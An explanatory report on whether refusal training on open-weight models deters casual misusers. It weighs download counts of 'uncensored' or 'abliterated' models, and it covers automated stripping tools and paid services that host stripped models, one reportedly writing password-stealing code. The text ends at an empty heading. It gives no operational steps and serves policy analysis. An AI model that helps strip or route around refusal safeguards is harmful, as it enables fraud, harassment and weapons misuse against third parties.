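# Refusal training on open-weight models as a deterrent to casual misuse

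## What is the casual-misuse argument for refusal training?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download in the form of its weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. People can then run the model on their own computers, alter it and share it. Developers usually give such models refusal training, which follows the main training run and teaches a model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with a bomb or a fraud. Anyone with the weights can undo that training. According to the casual-misuse argument, developers should still train models to refuse, because most people who would misuse a model lack the skill or motivation to get past the refusals.

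### Open weights and refusals

Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text. It continues whatever text it receives and does not refuse requests. They then train it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. In one common method, people rate the model's answers and the developer trains it to favour the kind they prefer. Developers also write prompts designed to draw out harmful answers and train the model to refuse them. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes both methods and distinguishes them from another safeguard, removing harmful material from the training text. A model trained without material on a subject can give little help with it, whereas a model trained to refuse may still contain the answer. The stock model is the instruction-following version that the developer releases, with its refusal training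 intact.

Undoing the refusals is cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who reversed the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. Uploaders often label such stripped models "uncensored" or "abliterated".

A company that runs a model on its own servers can supplement refusal training by filtering what goes in and out, watching for abuse and closing accounts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that few of these other safeguards survive the release of weights, because users can switch off any filter that comes with the model, nobody can monitor them centrally, and the developer cannot recall the copies. That leaves the safeguards built into the weights, and refusal training is a large part of those. Open models are also getting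 stronger. In June, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put them perhaps only five to seven months behind the leading systems.

### Four premises

*Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, an essay by Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, is an early and full statement of the argument. They use "model alignment" to mean refusal training and related methods. They call it "pointless against adversaries who can write code or have even a small budget", since such people can alter an open model or pay someone to do it. They think it works against "casual adversaries", such as a teenager who wants dozens of bullying messages that seem to come from different people.

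Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *International AI Safety Report*, the closest thing the field has to an official survey of the evidence. They write that "many users will not have the skill or incentive to remove safeguards", but that "highly motivated malicious actors are a concern". They cite several studies for the claim that safeguards are easy to remove, but none for the claim about users, so that claim rests on their judgement as well-informed people. It also covers users in general, most of whom have no harmful aim and no reason to want the safeguards removed. The argument needs a narrower claim about the people who do have a harmful aim.

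For refusal training on open-weight models to prevent harm in the way the argument supposes, four things have to be true:

1. Many would-be misusers use open-weight models.
2. Most of those people run the stock model.
3. The stock model refuses them.
4. A useful share of the people it refuses then give up.

Refusals stop a would-be misuser only if all four steps of the argument hold for that person, so modest doubts about each step add up to a large doubt about the whole argument. If each step held for 80% of the people who reached it, refusals would stop about 41% of would-be misusers. If each step held for 50%, refusals would stop about 6%.

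If few misusers use open-weight models, refusal training on those models has almost nobody to deter. This is possible because, as Narayanan and colleagues write in their essay, "regular people use products, not technologies", and lack the time or expertise to install an open model and tinker with it. They were defending refusals in chatbots such as ChatGPT, where the company has other defences behind the refusal. Applied to downloaded models, their observation weakens the argument for refusal training, because less skilled people are more likely to use a commercial chatbot instead. But installation has become easier since they wrote. The smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models of August 2025, gpt-oss-20b, runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. People can also use open-weight models without installing anything, through hosted models that a company runs on its own servers and offers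 through a website or programming interface.

Misusers might also run something other than the stock version of an open-weight model, and so never encounter its refusals. Some would look for a model with the refusals removed, but others could end up with one unintentionally, through an app that includes it or a forum recommendation. Some developers also publish the base model, which has not been through refusal training. Google does this for its Gemma 4 models, though a base model is awkward to use for anyone who expects a chatbot.

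The stock model may also simply answer. Refusal training catches harmful requests unevenly, and developers have a commercial reason not to make it too strict, since a model that refuses innocent questions annoys its users. In the model card for *Gemma 4 31B* (the developer's document describing the release), Google DeepMind reports "minimal policy violations" in its safety tests while keeping unjustified refusals low. These two goals conflict when a harmful request looks like an ordinary one. For example, a fraudster's email to a bank's customers can read much like a real notice from the bank.

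The usual evidence on this point comes from refusal tests, in which researchers send a model harmful requests and count how many it answers. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, see a flaw in using such tests to judge the danger of an open release, because they cover only the version the developer released, and a determined attacker will alter it. This limitation hardly matters for the casual-misuse argument, which assumes that casual misusers run the released version.

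Finally, people who meet a refusal may reword the request, download a version of the model with the refusal training removed, or turn to another tool, such as a search engine. If nearly everyone does this, which is called displacement, refusal training delays misusers by a few minutes and prevents very little. The share who must give up for the training to be worthwhile depends on how much refusals burden legitimate users, so even a small share might be enough. The premise that enough people give up is also the hardest of the four to check, because nobody keeps central records of what people ask a model on their own machines, and a person who gives up leaves no trace. Download counts can show which version people start with, but not what they do after the first refusal.

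### Why developers say they do it

Developers know that refusal training can be removed. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI warns that "determined attackers could fine-tune them to bypass safety refusals", and that it could then neither add protections nor revoke access. It still trained the models to refuse a wide range of content. OpenAI describes the models as following its safety policies "by default" and leaves businesses that build on them to decide what else they need, adding that some will have to install extra safeguards to match the protection of its own products. On this account, refusal training gives everyone downstream a starting point. OpenAI comes close to the casual-misuse argument only with the adjective "determined", which implies that there are less determined attackers whom the refusals might stop.

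Google's reasons have shifted somewhat. *Gemma* (2024), its report on its first open-weight Gemma models, starts from the fact that they lack a layer of defence. Google tried to make up for this by filtering the training data and testing the model for safety before release. A year later, the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) said the purpose of its safety work was "to reduce risks to Gemma 3 users". That phrase refers to the people using the model, and only indirectly to anyone they might harm. The same report says that Google had not yet received any reports of malicious use of Gemma, and that it expects the release to have a negligible effect on overall risk because larger open models are already available. The lack of reports is weak evidence, because outsiders can see little of what happens on private machines.

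Google DeepMind opens its safety section for Gemma 4 with business customers, saying that open models are becoming "central to enterprise infrastructure". It states that the models go through the same safety evaluations as its closed Gemini models. The content it aims to prevent includes the promotion of suicide, where the person at risk is the user.

These reasons can hold even if the casual-misuse argument fails. A company that uses a stock model for customer service wants it to decline abusive requests whether or not this deters any criminals, and a distressed user who isn't trying to misuse the model still needs protection from its answers. *AI safety is not a model property*, a later essay in the newsletter that published the piece by Narayanan and colleagues, argues that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, but that models should still refuse to produce content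 that is wrong in itself, such as sexual imagery of children.

The clearest official statement of the casual-misuse argument is about the content filters that some developers release alongside their models. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that users can trivially disable these filters but still sees three uses for them. They can guard against accidental harm, guard against harmful use by "unsophisticated actors", and serve as ready-made parts for companies building products. All three uses carry over to refusals, perhaps with more force, because refusals are built into the model, while a filter is a separate program that a user can leave out.

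### One person can strip a model for everyone

Critics reply that only one person has to remove a model's refusals, so it matters little how many misusers could do it themselves. That person can upload the result to a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face that hosts models for download, and everyone else then only needs to find it. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), in *Can open weight models ever be safe*, makes the same point and adds that the work takes little expertise or money. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of how models with their refusals removed spread, distinguishes the people who make these models from those who copy and re-upload them, and counts more than twice as many redistributed copies as originals.

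This objection defeats half the argument. If people can download models with the refusals already removed, the fact that most people cannot write the code to remove them is a weak argument for refusal training. Narayanan and colleagues had already noted that such models were publicly available, and used this to show that refusals are no defence against a scammer or a terrorist group.

The other half concerns will, and the objection is weaker here. To use a stripped model, a person must know that stripped models exist, look for one, choose among many uploads of uneven quality, and replace a model that already works. None of this is difficult, but people often stay with what they have, and the casual-misuse argument now rests on that tendency. Bengio and colleagues make a similar assumption about hosting sites that take down harmful models. They suggest that removal is a significant barrier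 to many "casual malicious users", though motivated ones will find a copy elsewhere. Where sites leave stripped models up, and the same search finds them alongside the stock versions, that barrier is absent and the remaining obstacle is the user's own indifference.

### Casual and determined misusers

The argument depends on how much effort a person will make. A casual misuser has a harmful aim but will spend little time or skill on getting a model to help. A determined misuser will spend the time, money or skill needed to get around a refusal. The distinction doesn't depend on how serious the intended harm is. Someone who asks a chatbot about poisons in a moment of rage, and drops the idea at the first refusal, is a casual misuser even though the aim was murder. A person who runs small online frauds for a living, and tries one model after another until something works, is a determined misuser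 whose individual crimes may be minor.

Ability doesn't determine who is a casual misuser either. A professional programmer could strip the refusal training from a model in an evening but may not care enough to do it for a cruel joke, and in that case is a casual misuser. The opposite case, a determined person with little AI skill, is more worrying. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that developers describe the people they fear by six attributes, including technical sophistication with AI, knowledge of the harmful subject, money and time horizon. One of its worked examples is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who acts alone, has little money and has barely used AI beyond ordinary consumer chatbots. This person looks like a beginner in AI skill but is not a casual misuser, having pursued the plan for months, far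 longer than it takes to find a model already stripped of its refusal training.

Planning times suggest how common such patience is among the most dangerous people. Zhang draws on a study of American terrorism cases from 1980 to 2016, of which 272 had usable information on timing. About 5% involved less than a day of planning, and one in five involved ten days or less. The other four-fifths took longer, which is ample time to look for another model after a refusal. People with that much time may not be willing to spend it that way, and the cases largely predate these tools. Still, they give little reason to expect that most people planning political violence are casual in the sense the argument needs. The argument is more plausible for impulsive acts and for harms that people commit because they are easy.

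Developers seldom draw this distinction in their own policies. Zhang collected the descriptions of misusers in the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and mostly found labels for skill and resources, such as Amazon's "non-subject matter expert", Microsoft's "low-skilled actor" and OpenAI's "novice". A few are more specific. Magic, a maker of coding models, describes an undergraduate-level attacker with three months and $1 million of computing. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, largely haven't published such descriptions. A "novice" could be the teenager with the bullying messages or the patient microbiologist, but refusal training has a reasonable chance of stopping only the teenager.

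## How often are stripped models downloaded compared with stock ones?

The casual-misuse argument holds only if most would-be misusers run the stock model. Nobody can poll misusers about which models they run, so the nearest evidence is how often people download each kind. Most of this evidence comes from Hugging Face, the main model hub, which publishes a running download count for nearly every model it hosts. Stripped models accounted for about 5% of language-model downloads up to September 2025, according to the most suitable figures. Other reasonable methods give estimates from about 2% to 13%. Even an exact figure would be a poor guide to what misusers run, because they are probably a tiny fraction of the people who download models.

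### Two counts of stripped models

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched the names, tags and descriptions of models on Hugging Face up to 9 September 2025 for 18 words and word stems that tend to mark a stripped model, such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "decensor". Sokhansanj discarded models that don't write text, such as image generators and speech recognisers, which left 8,608 repositories (pages that each hold one upload, usually a single model) from 1,303 accounts. These repositories had 43.1 million downloads in total, but Hugging Face gave no count for 837 of them, nearly a tenth. If people downloaded those as often as the rest, the total would be about 48 million.

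At the time, the stock model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had 38.4 million downloads, almost as many as all the stripped models Sokhansanj could find combined. It comes from the Chinese company Alibaba and is small enough to run on a good home computer.

Most downloads of stripped models come from a few accounts. One account hosts 1,593 of the repositories and has 21.5% of the downloads. The top five accounts have 60.6% and the top 20 have 85.8%. The other 1,283 accounts host nearly 4,000 repositories between them, with an average of about 1,500 downloads each. The number of stripped models on the hub is therefore a bad measure of how many people use them.

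The keyword search probably catches some models it shouldn't and misses others. Its keywords include "roleplay" and "unlock", which can describe a model whose maker never altered its refusals, and Sokhansanj kept ambiguous cases. Stripped models with bland names and descriptions don't show up in the search. Sokhansanj also tested 20 of the models and found that they answered harmful requests far more often than stock models do. But the selection favoured models that looked modified, so the test cannot show how many of the 8,608 are false matches.

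Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tried to find the uncensored models that a keyword search misses. Uploaders often record which model and training data they started from, even when they don't say what the result will do. The team collected 17,104 candidate language models by searching Hugging Face for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and for the names of 41 mainstream models, then linked each candidate to its parent models and training datasets. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as censored, mostly from what the uploaders had written about them, and trained a neural network to label the rest from their descriptions and their links to other models and datasets. If someone builds a model from an uncensored parent, using data from which all refusals have been deleted, the network can recognise the result as uncensored even if its description doesn't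 say so.

On models whose labels the team already knew, the network was right 98.9% of the time, compared with 74% for a simple keyword search. The network identified 11,598 uncensored models as of 1 July 2025. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in all, four times Sokhansanj's total.

Much of the gap comes from a difference in definition. Lin and colleagues count any language model that lacks proper safeguards, including those that never had refusals for anyone to remove. The most popular model on their list is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model from the French company Mistral, with nearly 20 million downloads. The ten most popular together have 85 million, almost half of the total:

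- Five are base models, with 50 million downloads. Apart from Mistral's, these are older models from the GPT-Neo and GPT-J families, which were on Hugging Face before ChatGPT existed.
- Two are instruction-following models that Mistral itself released, with 23 million downloads.
- Three are chat or role-play models that other developers trained, with 12 million downloads.

None of the ten is a stock model that someone has stripped. Without them, the total falls to 94 million.

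That figure may still be too high. Lin and colleagues report that 25 of the models have more than a million downloads each, so the fifteen just below the top ten must together have between 15 and 38 million downloads. If those fifteen are also mostly base models and official releases, the stripped total would be between 56 and 79 million, not far above Sokhansanj's figure. About three-quarters of the models on the list are compressed copies of other uploads, so the number of distinct stripped models is much smaller than 11,598.

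The broader definition is useful because base models don't refuse either, but many people who download them are developers who want to build something else from them. The narrower count is therefore the better starting point for judging whether misusers get hold of models with the refusals removed. A fair range for mid-2025 is 43 million to 94 million downloads.

### Choosing what to compare them with

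Stripped models would look negligible compared with everything on Hugging Face. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives 2.7 billion downloads for Chinese models in 2025, or 44.2% of the total, which implies about 6 billion downloads overall. Sokhansanj's figure of 43.1 million downloads for stripped models would be less than 1% of that total, even though the total covers only models in their first year.

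Most of those downloads are unrelated to chatbots. The hub also hosts image generators, speech recognisers and embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a search engine can compare documents. An embedding model cannot answer requests. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of a report by Hugging Face, one small embedding model was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months, 36 times the total for all of Sokhansanj's stripped models since they first appeared. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, reports from the same source that models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads among models that declare their size. Few people would choose a text generator that small as a chatbot.

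The most careful data on downloads come from Hugging Face's internal logs. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, a team that includes Hugging Face staff, analysed the logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted each user at most once a day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 2.2 billion downloads across all types of model. Among the most popular models, which they classified by hand, text generators accounted for about 20% of downloads in 2025, up from 11% in 2023.

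Sokhansanj's 43.1 million can't be fairly compared with the 2.2 billion, because Longpre and colleagues removed repeated requests from their count, while Sokhansanj used public figures that still include them. The same model would have a higher count under Sokhansanj's method, so combining the two sources would exaggerate the stripped share. For example, if text generators had 20% of the 2.2 billion, or about 440 million, the stripped share would come out at about a tenth, which would be too high. Longpre and colleagues have published their dataset, and counting the stripped models within it, under the same rule for repeats, would give a better estimate than mixing the two sources.

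*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) provides a more suitable comparison. It tracks Hugging Face downloads of about 1,500 open-weight language models from the main developers, excluding embedding models and image generators. The total was 339 million in March 2025 and 2.04 billion a year later. For September 2025, when Sokhansanj's search ended, the report gives figures only for the two largest families, Alibaba's Qwen (325.4 million) and Meta's Llama (323.7 million). If the total for all tracked models grew at a steady percentage rate over the year, it would have been about 830 million in early September, and stripped models would have made up about 5% of the combined downloads.

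The table shows how much the stripped models' share of downloads depends on the figures chosen. Each share is the number of downloads of stripped models divided by the total for stripped and comparison models.

| Stripped downloads | Comparison | Stripped share |
|---|---|---|
| 43 million (Sokhansanj) | Qwen and Llama only, September 2025: 649 million (Lambert and Brand) | 6% |
| 43 million (Sokhansanj) | All tracked language models, September 2025: about 830 million, interpolated from Lambert and Brand | 5% |
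| 94 million (Lin and colleagues, without their top ten) | All tracked language models, July 2025: about 620 million, interpolated from Lambert and Brand | 13% |

The true share of downloads is more likely to be below 5% than above it. One reason is that Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from their data up to July 2025, and Sokhansanj did not. Unfiltered figures for stock models are much higher. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) used public counts and found more than 750 million downloads in 2025 for the smaller Qwen2.5 models and more than 500 million for Llama 3.1 and 3.2. Sokhansanj's total is about 3% of that combined 1.25 billion. The dates don't match exactly, since the figures from Praas, Balland and Ríos run to December and cover a single year, but the comparison also leaves out every other family of stock models, and including them would lower the share.

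The other reason is repackaged copies, which volunteers compress or reformat so that a model runs on an ordinary computer. Sokhansanj's total includes repackaged copies of stripped models, while Lambert and Brand's list of mainline models leaves out the copies of stock models that other people upload. Longpre and colleagues found that a single group, which repackages models for a desktop app called LM Studio, had 16.4% of all downloads of models released in the year to August 2025. Adding repackaged stock models and the missing families to the stock total could lower the stripped share to about 2%.

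The data aren't good enough to remove repackaged copies from the stripped total, which would be the simpler approach. Sokhansanj attributes only 10.1% of stripped downloads to repositories whose labels mention compression, but describes several of the biggest uploaders as people who convert models in bulk, so the labels probably miss many repackaged copies.

Lambert and Brand's list includes some base models, which are not stock models. Among the ten most popular models in each of the two most downloaded size classes, base models account for about 8% of downloads. Leaving them out would raise the stripped share by less than half a percentage point.

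These estimates are from mid-2025, and downloads of both kinds of model have grown a great deal since. In June 2026, Hugging Face listed 437,000 downloads in a month for one stripped version of Google's Gemma 4. That alone doesn't show that the stripped share has risen, because stock models are also downloaded in large numbers. Lambert and Brand put downloads from the nine largest developers at about 225 million in February 2026. To keep a 5% share at that rate, stripped models would need about 12 million downloads a month, roughly 27 times as many as that Gemma version had.

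### What a download count measures

Hugging Face counts a download when a computer requests one or more of a model's files, whether or not a person prompted the request. For most models, the counted file is a short settings file that software reads before loading the model. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, every request for such a file counts, including "HEAD" requests, which ask for information about a file without fetching it. A program that only checks whether a model has changed can therefore add to the count.

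Software developers also run automated tests that download a model repeatedly. Longpre and colleagues cite vLLM, a program for running language models, whose tests download a tiny model from 2022 that hardly anyone uses for anything else. Rented servers add more requests, because each fresh machine has to fetch the model when it starts. Hugging Face (2026) acknowledges in its spring review of the hub that automated systems inflate the counts of small models.

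The download count of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suggests how large this effect can be. It rose from 38.4 million in September 2025 to 133.8 million by 23 May 2026. Alibaba released the model in September 2024 and had brought out two newer generations by May 2026. Hugging Face says that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average. The growth in the model's second year probably came from software that companies and testers had built to use it, which kept requesting it, rather than from people discovering it.

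Well over half of the public download count probably consists of repeated requests. The public counts imply about 6 billion downloads in 2025 for models in their first year. Longpre and colleagues removed repeats from the internal logs and found 2.2 billion downloads for models of all ages over more than five years. The comparison is rough because the two periods overlap only in part.

Repeat downloads distort the share of stripped models only if they inflate one count proportionally more than the other. They probably inflate the stock count more, because a company testing its software has good reason to use a well-known official model and little reason to use a stripped one. The share of people who download stripped models could therefore be higher than the share of downloads. If two-thirds of stock downloads were repeats and no stripped downloads were, the 5% estimate would rise to about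 13%, or to about 31% with the larger stripped total from Lin and colleagues' list. Both figures are extremes, since some downloads of stripped models are certainly repeats too.

Hugging Face's method of counting GGUF downloads can inflate the figures for stripped models in the same comparison. GGUF is a file format for running models on home computers, and a repository may offer the same model as many GGUF files with different levels of compression. Hugging Face counts each file separately, so a person who copies a whole repository with ten versions adds ten downloads. More than half of Sokhansanj's repositories contain GGUF files. Hugging Face says that most people download just one, so the distortion should be modest.

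Download counts don't capture use through hosted services, where a company downloads a model once and then serves any number of customers. Many people use stock models this way. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosted models. Elsewhere, Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications built on uncensored models. But the big hosting services mostly offer stock models, so stripped models probably have a smaller share of all use than of downloads.

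People also get models outside Hugging Face, from other hubs, shared drives or friends. About a third of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues found were also available on at least one of five other hosting platforms. Sokhansanj argues that these alternatives are far less popular and that there is no evidence of a different pattern there. But uploaders whose models break a hub's rules have a reason to move them elsewhere, so stripped models may be more common on less strict sites.

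Outsiders can do little to correct for these problems. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes logs that would let a publisher work out how many different users download its models, but the company sells them only to organisations on its most expensive plan, and only for their own models. The public totals aren't entirely stable either. In July 2026, a thread on the company's forum, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, discussed all-time counts that had fallen from one day to the next.

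### What the share implies about misusers

Suppose a million people run open-weight models on their own computers, 10,000 of them (1%) run a stripped model, and 2,000 of the million are misusers.

All 2,000 misusers could be among the 10,000 people running a stripped model. In that case, one in five of those people would be a misuser, and refusal training on these models would stop no one. Or all 2,000 could run a stock model and encounter its refusals. If misusers chose their models as everyone else does, 20 would run a stripped model and 1,980 a stock one. The overall share of stripped models is 1% in all three cases.

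A short formula shows why the overall share is so uninformative. Let *s* be the share of all users who run a stripped model and *m* the share who are misusers. Let *p* be the chance that a misuser runs a stripped model, and *q* the chance that anyone else does. Then

*s* = *mp* + (1 − *m*)*q*

In the example, *s* is 1% and *m* is 0.2%. If *p* is zero, *q* must be 1.00%, and if *p* is 100%, *q* must be 0.80%. *q* therefore differs by only a fifth of a percentage point between the case where misusers never run a stripped model and the case where they always do. Download counts that are uncertain by a factor of six are too imprecise to show a difference that small.

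The overall share would limit the proportion of misusers who run stripped models only if misusers outnumbered the people running those models. If the example had 20,000 misusers instead of 2,000, at least half would have to run something else, because only 10,000 people run stripped models. With a stripped share of 5%, the limit would apply only if more than one user in twenty were a misuser, which seems far too many.

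The share is more useful when combined with a guess about how much more likely misusers are than the average user to run a stripped model. If 5% of all users run one, and misusers are ten times as likely to do so as the average user, then half of all misusers run one, and the stock model's refusals can affect at most the other half. If the share is 2%, misusers would have to be 25 times as likely for half of them to run one. If it is 13%, four times would be enough. A low share therefore helps the casual-misuse argument a little, because misusers then have to differ more from the average user before the argument fails.

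Misusers probably differ from other users, though we can't tell from the download counts by how much. Refusals are a small nuisance to people who want help with emails or code, so most of them have no reason to look for another model. Someone who keeps asking for help with fraud runs into refusals far more often and has a much stronger reason to switch. A tenfold difference is quite plausible for people who regularly want that kind of help. It is less plausible for casual misusers, whose harmful request may be the first one the model has refused.

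A good part of the demand for stripped models seems to come from people who want fiction that stock models won't write. Lin and colleagues sorted the models on their list by what the uploaders' tags and descriptions advertised. About 30% advertised sexual or otherwise adult role-play and 20% adult storytelling, while fewer than 4% advertised help with hacking. (A model could fall into several categories.) These figures count models rather than downloads, and users can ask a model for things its uploader didn't advertise.

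Demand for stripped models for harmless uses makes it harder to infer anything about misusers from the number of people who use them. It also leaves a gap in the argument that refusal training deters casual misuse. Someone may install a stripped model for adult role-play, with no harmful aim, and keep it as their everyday chatbot. If they later ask it in anger how to hurt a former partner, they are a casual misuser, but the model is unlikely to refuse.

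## How easy is it for an unskilled person to get a stripped model?

An unskilled person can use a stripped model without knowing how to make one. Some websites offer stripped models in an ordinary browser, and a popular program for running models at home includes them in its library. Because using one takes little skill, refusal training can deter only casual misusers who don't know that stripped models exist or don't bother to look for one. Nobody seems to have measured how many people know about these models.

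### How one person's work reaches many users

The most detailed account of how stripped models spread is *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, which the AI security company 10a Labs published in September 2026. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and reviewed everything published by 15 prolific accounts. They collected 17,727 candidate repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026 and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them. GPT-5 rejected 30% as false matches. It classed 3,471 as original stripped models and 8,164 as repackaged copies, an average of 2.4 copies per original. The remaining 725 were blends of several models, or datasets for training a model to comply with harmful requests.

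For an unskilled user, the copies matter more than the originals because they are the ones that run easily at home. The number of copies per original varies widely, though. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, more than nine each. Without that producer, the average falls to 1.9 copies per original.

The people who strip models and the people who repackage them are mostly different. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had produced an original stripped model and at least 1,011 that had repackaged one, but only 24% of the producers did both. While 61% of producers published only one model, three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies. The largest of the three takes public requests, so someone who wants a particular model in a form that runs on a home computer can ask for it. Another describes itself as part of the same team, and stripped models are incidental to its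 collection of more than 26,000 conversions.

A developer then builds a repackaged copy into an application, and a user opens the application and types a request. Nobody in the chain needs to understand the steps before their own, and the user only has to find the application.

10a Labs relied on one AI classifier to decide which repositories to count, and did not compare its decisions with a human's or estimate its error rate. If one in ten of the repositories it accepted were false matches, the total would be too high by more than a thousand. The study also counted repositories rather than distinct models, so the same weights can appear many times in the total. The search left out Chinese hubs, private sharing and direct downloads, which would make the total too low.

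### Stripping a model became automatic

Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals required some knowledge of how language models work internally. Then a programmer released a free tool that automates the process. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that this can take just a few minutes. It quoted the head of Alice, a company that sells safety testing, as saying that a laptop costing about $400 was enough.

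The supply of stripped models grew as soon as the tool came into use in November 2025. 10a Labs counted about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before then and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts that had ever produced one rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. People who used the tool were also more likely to strip another model than people who used older methods.

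The tool probably caused most of the initial jump. In November 2025 its users produced 132 originals, and everyone else produced about 106, not far above the earlier monthly average. By early 2026 the tool accounted for 54% of the 338 new originals each month. That leaves about 150 a month from other methods, so something else may also have increased output. However, some of those 150 could be unlabelled products of the tool, because a fifth of all originals carry no sign of how they were made.

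Automation changed less for people with no technical skill than these figures suggest. Even before November 2025, they did not need to strip a model themselves, because about 640 accounts were already uploading stripped models. The bigger change is for people with a little skill, who can now strip a model themselves if nobody has uploaded a stripped version yet.

An unskilled person may seldom need to strip a model themselves, because they can buy access to one that is already stripped. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and on August 31 a Palo Alto startup called Abliteration began selling access to a stripped version, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. In October the company launched a cheaper service, according to *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* (Wright, 2026). The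 service runs on a stripped DeepSeek model whose version number, 1017, suggests that the original model was only six days old when the service launched.

### Applications, bots and websites

10a Labs also searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found 1,643 applications that use a stripped model, recommend one or select one by default. General-purpose chatbots made up 37% of them, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs each made up 16%.

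10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. This broad category includes tools for hacking, fraud and malware, as well as any content "that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". Only nine of the applications were dedicated malware generators. The company called the other 75% ambiguous, meaning people could use them for legitimate or harmful purposes.

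Most of these applications probably have few users. GitHub users can bookmark a project with a star, and all 1,643 applications together had about 11,600 stars. A group of 109 applications built on one producer's models had 4,264 of those stars, so the rest averaged fewer than five each. Applications on GitHub are also often hard for beginners to use, since the user typically has to download the code and get it running.

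New applications appeared at a rate of about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before automation multiplied the supply of stripped models. 10a Labs therefore links the faster growth to easier installation, particularly through Ollama, a free program that downloads a model from its own library and runs it. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of the applications, compared with 14% for direct downloads from Hugging Face. One family of stripped models powers 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama's library includes it by default.

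This explanation is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. AI coding assistants also made applications much easier to write in 2025, and 10a Labs did not check whether applications built on stock models grew just as fast. If easier installation was the cause, that partly supports the casual-misuse argument. Even developers, who are more skilled than most people, mostly chose whichever stripped model took the least effort, and casual misusers may be at least as sensitive to small obstacles. But the argument gets weaker as these obstacles shrink, and they keep shrinking for reasons unrelated to crime. People want an easy way to run any model, and a program that makes stock models easy to install does the same for stripped ones.

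People can use a stripped model through a bot or website without installing anything. 10a Labs found 110 applications that refer to Telegram, a messaging service where bots can let people message a stripped model as they would a friend. That figure counts code, so it doesn't show how many bots were running or how many people used them.

Some companies host stripped models and charge for access. Venice.ai offers 144 models for text, images, video and audio, some mainstream and others that it advertises as uncensored. It commissioned one of its stripped models from a well-known producer. Hobbyists then made 73 repackaged copies of that model, so it is also available on the free hub. Venice reports a refusal rate of 2.2%. Price is hardly an obstacle, since one of its uncensored models costs $0.20 per million tokens of input, or roughly 750,000 words.

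Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup, sells mainly to businesses. On its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, it offers a free trial and lists security testers and government contractors among its intended customers. Customers can set their own rules about what the model should refuse. The company told Gizmodo its models won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. Wright cites tests by the news site TechCrunch in which the service wrote code to steal saved passwords and agreed to help grow a dangerous pathogen.

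Other services are aimed at ordinary users. *Uncensored AI Chat*, the home page of a small chat service, advertises 128 models, 15 of them uncensored, with free credits for guests who don't register. Someone who can use ChatGPT can use this. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* is for programmers, and sends their requests to stripped models hosted by several independent companies. A year earlier, Sokhansanj had found only one uncensored model on OpenRouter, a similar service for models in general. The business has evidently grown since then, because a router is only useful if there are several hosts to choose between. The descriptions of the chat service and the AllModels router are the companies' own, and don't include customer numbers.

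Hosting also gives unskilled people access to more capable models. About 41% of the uploads that 10a Labs found have between three and eight billion parameters, a size that suits a laptop or home graphics card. Much larger models such as GLM-5.3 need expensive hardware, which hosting companies supply. Before such services existed, a person without money or expertise could mostly run only small stripped models, so refusals offered less protection on small models than on large ones. That person may now need only a browser and a small payment to use a large stripped model.

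A host could watch for abuse and close accounts, but some choose not to. Abliteration advertises that by default it keeps no record of customers' prompts or the model's answers. Gizmodo reported in September that no US federal policy required developers to build in particular safeguards. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (July 2026) calls for legal obligations on companies that host models as well as those that develop them. Such rules could restore some of the obstacle to misuse for people who depend on websites, but they would not affect people who run models at home.

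### Why the public counts differ

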